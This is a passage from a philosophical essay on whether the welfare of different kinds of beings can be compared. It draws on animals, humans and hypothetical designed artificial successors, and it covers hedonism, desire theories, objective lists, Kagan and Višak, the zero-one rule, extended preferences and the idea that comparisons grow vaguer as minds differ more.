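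The designers could even improve a successor's score without changing its life. Suppose they build one to prove 1,000 theorems a year, and it proves 600. They then build another with an identical mind, which also proves 600, but this time they set the target at 600. The first achieves 60 per cent of its purpose and the second achieves 100 per cent. If neither knows or cares what its target is, it is hard to believe that the second has a better life.

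A follower of Foot could reply that a being's nature isn't the same as the purpose somebody has for it. Farmers have bred chickens to gain weight so fast that many go lame. A lame chicken may be the weight the breeder wanted, but it isn't flourishing, because it has needs that don't come from the breeder's plans, such as walking and scratching for food. But the designers of a successor could choose its needs and desires along with its purpose, so that they never conflict. The warehouse successor would then have no unmet needs for us to point to.

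Taylor's theory doesn't settle whether the warehouse successor can flourish. The theory gives moral standing to individual living organisms, according to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*. In his 1981 article, Taylor leaves open whether machines, especially self-regulating ones, can have a good of their own. A thermostat plausibly has none, because its goals are those of the people who use it. A successor that enjoys its work and would suffer if it failed has a much stronger claim to a good of its own, even if somebody else gave it those feelings.

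McMahan's own view gives a more useful answer, because it measures a being by its capacities rather than its purpose. Suppose the warehouse successor could have been a great mathematician, but its designers keep it content with watching the temperature. It is then like another version of the Superchimp, one that keeps its intelligence but spends its life drugged. Both are unfortunate, however happy they feel. But if the designers never gave the successor any capacity for mathematics, it is like the contented dog and has nothing to regret. This view still faces the difficulty about potential, because engineers might be able to add that capacity with an upgrade. If every possible upgrade counts towards the successor's potential, it could never come close to flourishing.

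If designers create a successor by altering humans, we also have to ask which kind it belongs to. McMahan suggests that the Species Norm Account might regard a dog with human intelligence as a monster rather than an especially fortunate dog. A greatly altered human might likewise be a monster by the human norm but a perfect example of a new kind. Its designers could then turn it from a defective human into a flourishing successor just by persuading people to classify it differently.

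A shared list avoids this problem, and it explains why many people would be reluctant to call the warehouse successor's life good. If knowledge and rational agency are what count, that successor scores close to zero. But the same list might favour a different successor over us. Suppose one kind of successor could reach 1,000 points on a scale where the best possible human life scores 100. A successor that achieved only 20 per cent of its kind's potential would still score 200, twice as much as the best possible human life. People who use such a list to place human lives above dinosaur lives would have to accept this result, unless they could show that the list doesn't apply to artificial minds.

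The own-kind standard can't help the designers choose between the warehouse successor and the mathematician. The nature they choose determines which standard applies, and either successor could meet its own standard perfectly.

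## Does a neutral standard of welfare make different kinds comparable?

A *neutral standard* of welfare is the same for every kind of being, so designers can't change it by choosing a successor's nature. If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, for example, designers can improve a successor's life only by giving it more pleasure or less pain, whatever purpose they design it for.

Most philosophers think that a single account of welfare fits every being whose life can go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls this view invariabilism and says that it covers other animals and perhaps AI. Korsgaard and others disagree, and think that humans and other animals need different accounts. In support of a single account, Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, quotes Wayne Sumner's remark that he seems to mean the same thing by "welfare" when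 he talks about his cat's ear infection as when he talks about his friends. Korsgaard could agree that the word has one meaning and still deny that the same things make human and animal lives go well.

### Pleasure and pain

Hedonism counts only how a life feels. That includes a Triceratops's enjoyment of grazing and the pain of its broken horn, as well as Maria's delight in a proof and the daily pain from her kidneys. We can't be sure that a Triceratops felt anything, but scientists broadly agree that birds do, and birds descend from dinosaurs.

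Hedonism measures a successor's welfare by what the successor feels. If it feels nothing, welfare doesn't apply to it, so it isn't better off than someone in pain. Crisp (2003) points out in *Hedonism Reconsidered* that having no bad feelings isn't good for a stone.

Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. On his view, ten minutes of a pleasure is worth as much as twenty minutes of a pleasure half as intense, whoever feels it. We can then compare different kinds of being in principle, if intensity is the same quantity in all of them. One reason to doubt this is that even one person's pleasures, such as those of a good meal and a brisk walk, don't seem to share any particular sensation.

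In a 2003 draft, Crisp says that a pleasure is an experience we want because of how it feels. In the published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), he defends the older view that all enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". On the older view, a Triceratops's pleasure could feel more intense than Maria's. On the draft's view, we would have to ask which of them wanted its experience more, so hedonism would face the difficulties of comparing desires.

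According to hedonism, the accuracy of our experiences doesn't in itself affect our welfare. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you the experience of writing a great novel while you floated in a tank. Most people think that someone who spent a lifetime in the tank would miss something, but under hedonism that life could be as good as a real novelist's. Designers could build a successor that lived this way from the start, enjoying the company of friends who didn't exist.

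### Satisfied desires

Desire theories avoid this result, because Maria wants to prove theorems and not just to feel as though she has, and they count a drink as good for a thirsty Triceratops. They might also count some things as good for a successor that has desires but no feelings, if such a being is possible. The unfeeling successor described at the beginning wants nothing, so it has no welfare on these theories either.

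Suppose that in one day a Triceratops has 10 desires and satisfies 9, while Maria has 100 and satisfies 60. The Triceratops does better if we count the proportion satisfied, and Maria does better if we count the number. But counting the number has strange results. Derek Parfit imagined a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave it every morning. Taking it would give you an extra satisfied desire each day, but you seem to have no reason to start. A successor that wanted each second to be followed by another would have 86,400 desires satisfied a day without doing anything.

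Cleverer beings may not have more desires. A honeybee might want to visit every flower in a meadow. We could give more weight to stronger desires, but then we would need to know whether the bee wants its flower as much as Maria wants her proof. Višak mentions a controversy over whether desire theories allow comparisons between species at all. She is inclined to think they do, and says that if they don't, this counts against the theories rather than the comparisons. Someone who already doubted that different kinds are comparable could draw the opposite conclusion.

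On desire theories, it also doesn't matter whether a desire is worth having. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. On these theories, her life goes very well if she gets her wish, and so does the life of the successor that wants only to keep its warehouse at 20 degrees and does so.

### A list of goods

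An objective list theory can reject both lives, because it says that things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for us whether or not we want them. Most such lists also include pleasure. A Triceratops might score well for pleasure and perhaps for company, but badly for knowledge. If one being has more of everything on the list than another, its life goes better. Maria has more knowledge than the Triceratops but also more pain, so to compare them we have to know how much knowledge makes up for a given amount of pain. There may be no fact about this, just as there may be no fact about whether law or music is the better career.

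A successor that discovers a great deal but feels nothing might also score highly on the list. Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific advances, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid theory, on which knowledge and friendship benefit you only if you enjoy or want them. On such a theory, the successor's discoveries might benefit others without benefiting the successor.

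A list of goods can apply to every kind of being in the same terms and still favour the beings who wrote it. Octopuses live alone, so they score nothing for friendship, but it isn't clear that they are missing anything. If there are goods that only an octopus can enjoy, humans are unlikely to have thought of them.

### Kagan on welfare and status

According to Višak, most philosophers who write about the subject think that beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities can have more welfare. The fullest statement of this view is Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Kagan writes that "people are generally better off than animals (and chimpanzees, than mosquitos)", and that a person therefore loses much more by dying than a mouse does. By "people" he means beings with certain higher cognitive capacities, whatever their species. Great apes might qualify, but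 newborn babies don't. An artificial successor could presumably qualify too.

Kagan relies on an objective list. Advanced capacities make more goods available, such as deep friendships and great achievements, and better forms of those goods. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* quotes the thought experiment he uses to support this view. An average human life lasts more than 28,000 days, and Kagan wouldn't give up one of them for an extra lifetime as a fly. He concludes that a fly's life contains less than one ten-thousandth as much welfare as a person's.

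Rethink Priorities warns that such choices may reflect tastes unrelated to welfare. Someone might trade a year of human life for a sparrow's life because they would love to fly, or prefer being a marlin to being a chimpanzee because they like swimming. The fly may lose in Kagan's test partly because flies disgust us.

Kagan considers the objection that a dog or squirrel would rank its own kind of life first. He replies that if a dog could think about such a question, it would be a person too. This reply explains why only people make these judgments, but it doesn't show that their judgments are fair. Kagan accepts that we should guard against prejudice, though he thinks it extremely unlikely that new facts about animals will change the ranking.

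Kagan also argues, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, that animals count morally but have a lower moral status than people. On his view, even if a toothache lowered Maria's welfare and a mouse's by the same amount, Maria's toothache would matter more. Peter Singer rejects this hierarchy, though he accepts that a person usually has more to lose by dying than a mouse. The review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) also opposes it. The essay rejects Kagan's premise that moral standing ultimately depends on agency, and his complaint that treating equal interests equally would demand too much of us.

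Kagan's reasoning about welfare also applies to beings with greater capacities than ours. If a successor had goods as far beyond our reach as friendship is beyond a fly's, it would be much better off than any human.

### Višak's case for equal capacity

Višak grants that people can think and feel in ways that mice can't, but doubts that this gives them a greater capacity for welfare. In her view, a happy mouse can be as well off as a happy human.

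Višak first challenges the arguments for a difference. Catia Faria's review of *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (Faria 2024) describes her response to Kagan's list. Višak asks why an animal that is solitary by nature should be worse off for lacking friends than a sociable animal that has them. This is a good question for anyone who includes friendship on the list without explaining why it is good for every kind of being. But Višak admits that she has no conclusive argument against the difference view.

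She then turns to the scientists who assess animal welfare. Mark Bracke compared hens in battery cages with dairy cows at pasture by scoring from 1 to 4 how well each animal's needs were met. Both got 4 for food and water. For rest, the cows got 4 and the hens 2, because the hens had only a wire floor and no perch. The averages over all needs were 3.19 for the cows and 2.16 for the hens, and Bracke concluded that the cows were better off.

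Bracke's scale has the same maximum for every species, which fits Višak's view. Someone who disagrees with her can still accept his scores as a measure of how close each animal comes to the best life it can have. Višak quotes Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, who think this is relatively easy to measure and that the hard part is comparing one species' best life with another's. Bracke's method can't be used to make that comparison, because it gives every species the same top score from the start.

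Višak argues that several theories of welfare allow different species to have an equal capacity for welfare, including the self-fulfilment theory she used to compare squirrels with humans. On other theories, a pig could have its desires or needs satisfied as fully as a human's, or feel as much pleasure.

Višak's remaining argument is that mice and humans probably have the same capacity for pleasure and pain because feelings evolved to serve the same function in both. As Faria summarises it, feelings help animals choose actions that benefit them. Pleasures are temporary and depend on the options an animal has. A mouse needs feelings to choose between a seed and a nap, just as Maria needs them to choose between two problems to work on.

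But the function doesn't seem to require the same capacity. If a seed gives one mouse 2 units of pleasure and a nap gives it 1, it will choose the seed. So will another mouse that gets 200 units from the seed and 100 from the nap. The argument also can't cover artificial successors, since natural selection didn't produce their feelings. Designers could presumably give two successors feelings with the same function but very different ranges of pleasure.

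Faria's main criticism is also about intensity. People vary a lot in their sensitivity to pain, and species differ in their senses, nervous systems and emotional lives, so it would be surprising if they all felt things equally intensely. She suggests Višak could reply that different responses to pain needn't mean different intensities. But Faria thinks Višak would have a stronger case if she had examined the evidence.

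Beings with equal capacity for welfare at each moment can still have unequal capacity over a lifetime. Višak accepts that longer lives can contain more welfare, so a cat is worse off than a human who is equally happy each day but lives much longer. By the same reasoning, an equally happy successor that lived for a thousand years would be better off than either. Faria asks whether anyone who wants to help the worst off should then give cats priority over most humans. Višak replies that this would do no good, because we can't extend the natural lifespan of cats. In response, Faria cites Peter Vallentyne's point that we may one day be able to enhance animals, and might then be obliged to do so.

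Višak also considers the objection that climate change might be good if it led to vast numbers of contented insects. She avoids this result partly by denying that we have reason to create happy beings. Faria adds that most insects die young and painfully, so more insects would probably mean more misery. Faria is more disappointed that the theory can't settle whether to prolong a human's life or an animal's. Višak accepts this limitation because she thinks the answer also depends on what we ought to do with facts about welfare.

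### Simpler minds might feel more

Jason Schukraft, who wrote about comparing species for Rethink Priorities, thinks that most theories of welfare imply some differences in capacity. One reason is that complex minds can combine different kinds of feeling. For example, emotional torture can make physical torture worse, and emotional intimacy can make physical intimacy better.

Schukraft also gives reasons why simpler minds might suffer more. One, close to a point of Korsgaard's, is that some animals can't tell themselves the pain will soon be over, as his dog can't at the vet. Another is that animals learn from pain what to avoid, and an animal that learns slowly may need a stronger signal. Schukraft thinks these reasons bear more on how bad an animal's pains usually are than on how bad they could be. If the reasons are right, a mouse's ordinary pains might be worse than ours even if our worst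 pain is worse than any mouse's.

How long a feeling seems to last may vary too. If time seems to pass more slowly for an animal than for us, a minute of pain may feel longer to it. An afternoon of suffering might feel much longer to a successor that ran a thousand times faster than a brain.

In Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, Schukraft uses evolution to set rough limits on how intense animals' feelings can be. He doubts the view that insects have at most the faintest feelings, because feelings evolved to make animals act, and very faint ones would do so badly. If he is right, the mouse with 1 or 2 units of pleasure might not bother to move. He also finds little evidence for the suggestion that a tiny brain could feel a small injury as the worst thing in the world, and notes that an animal in constant agony couldn't make good decisions.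 These limits rule out only the extremes, so they don't show that all species have the same range.

Evolution could also produce differences between species. Predators look for injured prey, so prey animals benefit from hiding their pain, and some may have evolved to do this by feeling less of it. Humans can get help by showing pain, which may be why some things hurt us that don't hurt other primates. Both ideas would suggest that Maria feels pain more intensely than a Triceratops, which *Tyrannosaurus* hunted, but they are speculative. Schukraft concludes more firmly that we have more reason to think humans and other mammals have roughly similar ranges than to think ours is much wider. He doesn't extend this conclusion to more distantly related animals, and there is no good way yet to measure intensity across species.

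Rethink Priorities also distinguishes what an animal could possibly feel from what members of its species commonly feel. Suppose pigs and chickens could both reach 100 in pleasure, but pigs commonly reach 90 and chickens only 10. Višak would be right that their capacities are equal in one sense, but pigs would usually have more to gain from our help.

### Haydn and the oyster

If welfare is intensity multiplied by duration, a dull life that lasts long enough can be better than a rich one. Crisp tests this with a story in which an angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be popular and cheerful, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long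 as the soul likes.

Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, and the oyster gets 1 unit a year. Haydn's total is 77,000, so the oyster's total exceeds his after 77,000 years. Many people say they would still choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lived. Others accept that the oyster's life would eventually be better.

People who always choose Haydn could give up hedonism and say that music and friendship are good in themselves. Crisp thinks they can remain hedonists. He describes a woman who enjoys ice-cold lemonade but says no amount of it could match her enjoyment of *Pride and Prejudice*, because of the novel's wit and characters. This is close to John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of higher quality. On Crisp's version, enjoyment is still the only thing that makes a life go well, but no amount of some enjoyments can equal others, so hedonists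 who agree with him have to give up Bentham's simple multiplication.

Crisp then lets the angel change your desires so that you want the oyster's pleasures much more than Haydn's. He accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for you. He suggests that we resist this because we judge by our own preference for a life like Haydn's, or because we think creativity is valuable even when nobody enjoys it. We may also imagine being bored in the warm bath, although the oyster never is.

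If no oyster's life, however long, is as good as Haydn's, then perhaps no grazing animal's life, however long and contented, is as good as a rich human life. But the angel could offer a choice between Haydn's life and that of a successor whose pleasures are as far above Haydn's as his are above the oyster's. Anyone who says that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's has to consider whether any amount of human pleasure could equal the successor's.

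### What both sides assume

Kagan and Višak disagree about whether a mouse can be as well off as a human, but both assume that the two belong on the same scale. If Korsgaard is right that we generally can't compare such lives, then Višak is as mistaken as Kagan, because lives that we can't compare aren't equally good. The soul's choice also relies on a shared scale, at least if the soul is trying to choose the life that would go better.

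Višak acknowledges that she takes comparability for granted. She points out that experts and ordinary people compare the welfare of different species without hesitation, and that laws on animal experiments and many moral theories require such comparisons. They are therefore common and useful, but people could still be making them on bad grounds. Dutch law, for example, lets farmers take calves, but not piglets, from their mothers immediately after birth. Višak suspects this is because farmers want to milk cows and not pigs. We need a theory of welfare to know what would make a comparison true.

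Hedonism gives the clearest answer. To accept that answer, we must believe that only feelings make a life go well or badly, and that the intensity of a feeling is the same quantity in a brain as in a machine that feels. If so, we can sensibly ask whether Maria's life goes worse than a Triceratops's, and the question probably has an answer, even if we can't find it. Finding one is hard even within a species. If two dogs get the same treat and one wags its tail faster, that dog may be enjoying the treat more or may just be more excitable.

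To accept a desire theory, we must believe that getting what you want is good for you even if someone else gave you the desire. We must also choose a way to compare satisfaction across beings. The proportion of a being's desires that are satisfied is easy to compare, but using it guarantees Višak's conclusion, because every fully satisfied being gets the same score. If we also count how strong the desires are, the comparison makes sense only if there is a fact about whether one being wants something more than another does.

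To accept a list of goods, we must believe that things like knowledge are good even for beings whose nature gives them no use for them. Then we can say that Haydn's life went better than that of an animal with less pleasure, no friends and no knowledge. But unless there is also a fact about how much each good counts, there may be no answer to whether Maria or the Triceratops has the better life, because she has more knowledge and it has less pain.

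## Is there a common unit of welfare across kinds?

A law that gives pigs larger pens makes the pigs better off and bacon more expensive. To decide whether the pigs gain more than the shoppers lose, we have to measure both in the same unit, and many economists doubt that anyone can do this even for two people. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) pointed out that A can't look into B's mind to measure what is going on there, and B can't look into A's. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people," he wrote, in a passage quoted in List (2002), *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*

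In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment, Robbins explained how he came to this view. He had read about an official in India who tried to explain Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, in which everybody's happiness counts equally, to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that this couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could think of no scientific way to prove him wrong. He went on treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical assumption. The claim that humans can be ten times as happy as pigs is of the same sort. It is more plausible than the Brahmin's, but we still need to know what would make it true.

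### The same preferences on another scale

Economists represent a being's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the being prefers. Suppose a pig prefers a wood to a straw pen and a straw pen to a bare crate. We can give the crate 0 and the wood 10. To find a number for the straw pen, we offer the pig a choice between the straw pen for certain and a gamble that leads either to the wood or to the crate. If the pig is indifferent when the gamble has a 60 per cent chance of leading to the wood, the straw pen gets 6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

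We chose the 0 and the 10 ourselves. If we multiply every number by 10 and add 32, the crate gets 32, the straw pen 92 and the wood 132, and these numbers fit the pig's choices just as well. In general, if *u* represents a being's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any *a* above 0 and any *b*. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit in the same way. Both scales put the straw pen 60 per cent of the way from the crate to the wood, because the pig's preferences determine that proportion, while the unit and the zero depend only on which scale we choose.

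Suppose the law on pens raises a pig's utility by 4 and lowers Maria's by 1, because she pays more for bacon. The total is +3, so the law seems worth having. But we could just as well multiply Maria's scale by 10. She then loses 10, and the total is −6, although her preferences and the gambles she would accept haven't changed. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that when we derive utilities from each individual's separate ranking, their sum isn't well defined.

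The choice of zero causes another problem. Adding 100 to all of Maria's numbers doesn't change how much she gains or loses, but it may change whether she seems better off than the pig. List therefore separates comparisons of gains from comparisons of levels, and adds a third type, based only on whether someone is above or below a meaningful zero, such as the line between pleasure and pain. This third type is useful for comparing kinds. If a crated pig's life is bad on balance and Maria's is good on balance, she is better off than the pig, whatever unit we use for each.

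Gambles may also fail to measure welfare at all. A cautious pig might keep the straw pen rather than risk the crate for a chance at the wood, even if the wood would be far better for it. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected on similar grounds that utility in this technical sense may not match how well off someone is. Greaves replies that before anyone measured utility with gambles, people probably had no precise idea of how much better one outcome was than another, so gambles give the idea its first precise meaning. If she is right, the size of a gain was somewhat indeterminate even for a single person, before any comparison with other people's gains.

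We can't easily do without comparing welfare between individuals. Kenneth Arrow proved that if we have only each individual's separate ranking of three or more outcomes, no method of combining the rankings meets a few modest conditions at once, such as preferring an outcome that is better for everyone and not letting one individual dictate the result. According to *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023), the most influential explanation is that separate rankings contain too little information. Some methods do meet the conditions if we can also compare one individual's welfare with another's.

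None of this shows that there is no common unit. We can't add a height in feet to a height in metres, but we can still compare the heights. Nebel distinguishes welfare from the numbers that represent it. If everyone's utility number doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may just have halved the unit. When we multiplied Maria's scale by 10, we only changed the unit. But suppose a drug made all her pleasures and pains ten times as intense. Like the mouse with the stronger pleasures, she might still make the same choices, yet the law would now deprive her of ten times as much enjoyment. A hedonist can say that she would lose ten times as much welfare, but this is harder to say for someone who thinks that welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, because the drug hasn't changed her preferences.

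### The zero-one rule

One way to get a common unit is the *zero-one rule*, which sets each being's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Suppose the pig's best and worst outcomes are 40 units apart on its original scale, and Maria's are 100 apart on hers. The law moves the pig a tenth of the way up its scale and Maria a hundredth of the way down hers, so the total change is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Multiplying Maria's original scale by 10 no longer affects this total, because it also multiplies the distance between her best and worst outcomes by 10.

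In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that anyone who identifies welfare with satisfied preferences has to use this rule. A being at the bottom of its ranking has none of its preferences satisfied, and a being at the top has them satisfied as fully as possible. Anyone who objects that Maria's worst outcome is lower than the pig's, meaning that she would suffer more, is measuring welfare by suffering and has given up the preference theory.

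We could instead rank each one's outcomes from worst to best and compare places, so that Maria's third-lowest outcome is as good for her as the pig's third-lowest is for the pig. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes this as one option for preference theorists. Hausman had already objected that the number of places depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we split the straw pen into a straw pen on dry days and a straw pen on wet days, the wood moves up a place, although nothing has changed for the pig. And if we include gambles, there are infinitely many outcomes between the crate and the wood.

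The zero-one rule gives strange results for very different beings. Suppose an oyster has preferences, and compare it with a vast mind that has thousands of friends and has worked on its projects for centuries. By this rule, taking the oyster from its worst outcome to its best does exactly as much good as doing the same for the vast mind. Now suppose we could move two oysters from 0 to 1 by bringing about everything the vast mind most dreads, so that it falls from 1 to 0. Total welfare would rise by 2 − 1 = 1, so anyone who wanted to maximize it would have to go ahead.

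Anyone who agrees with Višak that all species have an equal capacity for welfare might accept this. But Hausman's version of the rule has another awkward result, because his scale covers everything a being has ever conceived. Maria can imagine centuries of perfect health in which to prove theorems, so even a very good human life may leave her far below 1. The pig presumably can't imagine anything much better than the wood, so it gets close to 1 just by being there. Being good at imagining bliss therefore lowers a person's welfare score, and being good at imagining misery raises it. A successor that could always upgrade itself might have no best outcome, and then the rule couldn't give it a score.

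Hausman blames the preference theory for these results because he thinks the rule follows from it. He argues that morality requires us to compare how well off people are, and that the only way the preference theory allows us to do this is unacceptable. He concludes that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply to Hausman's article of the same name, thinks that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if we must reject every theory that doesn't allow acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible theories of the good too. For instance, one might use the same reasoning against hedonism if nothing makes it true that one creature's pain is more intense than another's.

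Greaves and Lederman suggest another way for preference theorists to avoid the rule. There may be facts about how strongly different individuals want things, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If so, the vast mind might want its friends to survive more than an oyster wants anything. Greaves and Lederman say this idea needs much more work. Its defenders would have to explain what makes one desire stronger than another, which is particularly hard when one belongs to an oyster and the other to a computer.

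### Asking someone who has lived both lives

Perhaps we could compare two lives by asking someone who knows both. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it. He believed that few people would agree to become an animal in return for a lifetime of an animal's pleasures, and concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". In his view, a pig that disagreed would do so because it knew only a pig's life.

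But Mill's judges have never been pigs. They have eaten, slept and lain in the sun, but always with a human's weak sense of smell and tendency to get bored. When they imagine living as a pig, they may imagine missing their books, which a pig wouldn't do. Kagan's question about whether he would swap a day of his life for a lifetime as a fly has a similar weakness.

Peter Singer tries to compare the value of different species' lives in *Practical Ethics*. He imagines that he can turn into a horse, having all of a horse's experiences and no others, and then back into a human. He then enters a third state in which he remembers exactly what both lives were like, and chooses which to live again. In effect, he would be comparing the value of the horse's life for the horse with the value of the human's life for the human. Singer admits that parts of this story may not make sense, but he thinks we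 can understand the choice well enough. He expects that we would generally prefer the life with more self-awareness and a wider range of experiences.

Singer's judge still needs some basis for choosing. Singer concedes that the third state might be more like being human than being a horse, because comparing lives takes reason and self-awareness. A judge who enjoys using his reason may well count its absence against the horse's life. With a horse's tastes he would probably choose the horse's life, and with neither set of tastes he would have no basis for choosing. Asking him to pick the life that felt better would assume hedonism and rely on his memory being accurate. His memory could mislead him, because a horse's terror at a flapping plastic bag might not seem so bad to someone who knows what the bag was.

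The same test could count against us. Suppose a successor simulated Maria's whole life and felt everything she feels. It might report that it is better to be a dissatisfied successor than a satisfied human, and that humans who disagree know only their own side of the question. People who trust Mill's judges about pigs seem to have no good reason to distrust the successor about humans. If they suspect it of judging by a successor's tastes, they should also suspect Mill's judges of judging by human tastes.

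### Preferring to be someone else

The economist John Harsanyi tried to turn such judgments into a method of measurement. Maria has ordinary preferences about her own life, such as preferring fish to meat. She may also have what Harsanyi called *extended preferences*, which are about being one individual or another. For example, she might prefer being herself, with her own tastes and a plate of fish, to being her neighbour Neil, with Neil's tastes and a steak. If she can rank gambles between such lives, we can put them all on one scale, as we did with the pig's three homes. The lives would then share a unit, so we couldn't multiply Maria's numbers by 10 without doing the same to Neil's.

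One objection is that Maria can't be Neil, let alone a pig, so it isn't clear what she would be preferring. Greaves and Lederman reply with David Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still believe that *he himself* is. We can understand this belief, and we can understand a preference for being Hume in the same way, even in someone who knows who she is. A sick person can likewise prefer to be cured although she knows that she won't be.

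This reply seems to work for pigs too, since we can understand a man who thinks he is a pig. Another proposal, from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, is harder to extend to animals. He suggests asking who someone with severe amnesia would prefer to turn out to be. She might hope she is Queen Victoria, but if she understands the question, she can already tell that she isn't a pig.

We also have to decide whose extended preferences count. Harsanyi thought everyone's are ultimately the same. If two people seem to disagree, he argued, we have left out of our description the causes that gave each person their tastes, and once we include them, both will rank the lives the same way. Broome rejects this argument in *Extended preferences* (1998) because he thinks it confuses the causes of a preference with its object. In his example, Olga values academic achievement and Neil values a high salary. Even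 if we tell Olga that as a banker she would love money, and explain exactly what would have made her love it, she may still not want to be that sort of person.

Greaves and Lederman conclude that preference theorists can't base comparisons on extended preferences without serious problems. Suppose the judges keep their own values. Olga might then prefer working at a university to working at a bank, even if she were Neil and loved money as he does. A ranking based on her judgment could make the university better for Neil although he prefers the bank, which contradicts the preference theory. If we try to respect both what each person prefers for themselves and whatever all the judges agree on, the ranking can be circular, with each of four lives better than the next and the last better than the first.

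To avoid this, we could require the judges to accept every fact about who is better off, but let them differ where there is no such fact. Two lives would then be incomparable whenever two rational, well-informed judges had opposite preferences about them. In a country of millions, somebody nearly always disagrees. A single judge who considered education a curse would stop us from saying that an educated life is better than an uneducated one that is otherwise the same.

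We could instead insist that fully rational judges would always agree, so Olga and Neil can't both be rational. But this makes the theory circular, because one life is better than another if rational judges prefer it, and judges are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people partly as those who add correctly.

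Animals make it harder to choose the judges. A pig presumably has no preference about being Maria, so any judges from Earth would all be human. They may favour human lives for the same reasons as Mill's judges. Artificial successors might have extended preferences of their own. If every judge had an equal say and the successors outnumbered us, they could decide how good a human life is.

### Comparisons that get vaguer by degrees

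Michael St. Jules, who writes about animal welfare, thinks that comparisons between minds get vaguer as the minds become less alike. If two brains work in exactly the same way, every state of one matches a state of the other, so we can compare pains between them as easily as pains within one brain. Suppose instead that the only difference is that a few of the neurons that make pain unpleasant are less sensitive in the second brain. The same injury might be between 0 and 0.01 units less unpleasant there. The comparison is still fairly precise, though there may be no exact figure.

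To compare brains that differ more, we can imagine turning one into the other in small steps. Suppose one step makes an experience between 1 and 4 units more unpleasant, and the next makes it between 1 and 3 units less unpleasant. The overall change in unpleasantness is then between −2 and +3 units. After another two steps like these, it is between −4 and +6. The range usually gets wider with each step, and for very different minds it may have no limits. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) had earlier proposed a mathematical model in which we can rank some combinations of physical and mental states but not others.

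On this view, how two minds work matters more for comparing their welfare than whether they belong to the same species. If a mind depends on how a brain functions and not on what the brain is made of, we could compare Maria's welfare very precisely with that of a silicon copy of her brain. A mouse would be harder to compare with her, and a successor designed from scratch might be harder still.

Even a wide range allows some comparisons. Suppose that breaking a leg is somewhere between 2 and 500 times as bad for a sheep as a mosquito bite is for Maria. We can't say how much worse the broken leg is, but it is worse at every point in the range. For a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, the range might run from no welfare to as much as a human has. St. Jules thinks that in practice it would then nearly always be indeterminate whether a choice affected nematodes or humans more.

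One reply is that the comparison never becomes impossible, only less certain. This is right if the range is wide only because we know so little about nematodes. But St. Jules also thinks there may be no exact fact to find, as with the two balding men. Even then, it makes sense to ask whose experience is more unpleasant, as long as nematodes feel something.

### What is new between kinds

The problem with scales arises even between identical twins, because the zero and the unit of each twin's utility function are arbitrary. If this showed that we can't compare Maria with a pig, it would also show that we can't compare Maria with her twin, which few people would accept. In another paper, Greaves and Lederman take it as obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. They add that the difference between the two was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream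 makes to a child. Disagreements like the one between Olga and Neil also arise within our own species.

List compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give their words different meanings. We manage to translate anyway, because we follow long-standing conventions about which translations to prefer. List thinks we can compare utilities in a similar way if we assume a fixed connection between utility and something we can observe. Suppose one guest finds Marmite revolting and another slightly prefers it to chocolate. You would probably serve chocolate, assuming that a look of disgust means much the same on both guests' faces.

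That assumption is reasonable for two people, who have similar bodies and can describe their feelings to each other, but less so for an oyster, which has no face and cannot speak. A successor could have a face and talk fluently, but its designers could make it look disgusted as often as they liked, regardless of what it felt. Researchers who compare species therefore have to rely on other signs and decide how much weight to give each one.

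Giving every being the same range of welfare is also harder to justify across kinds than between humans. When we do this for two humans, we may be slightly wrong about one of them, but we prevent people like the Brahmin from claiming that their happiness counts for more. For a human and an oyster, the zero-one rule assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether their ranges are equal. Bracke's scores for hens and cows made the same assumption. If the Brahmin had claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an oyster, he might well have been right, but he would have needed evidence about what he and the oyster could feel, because their preferences alone couldn't show it.

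## How have researchers put numbers on these comparisons?

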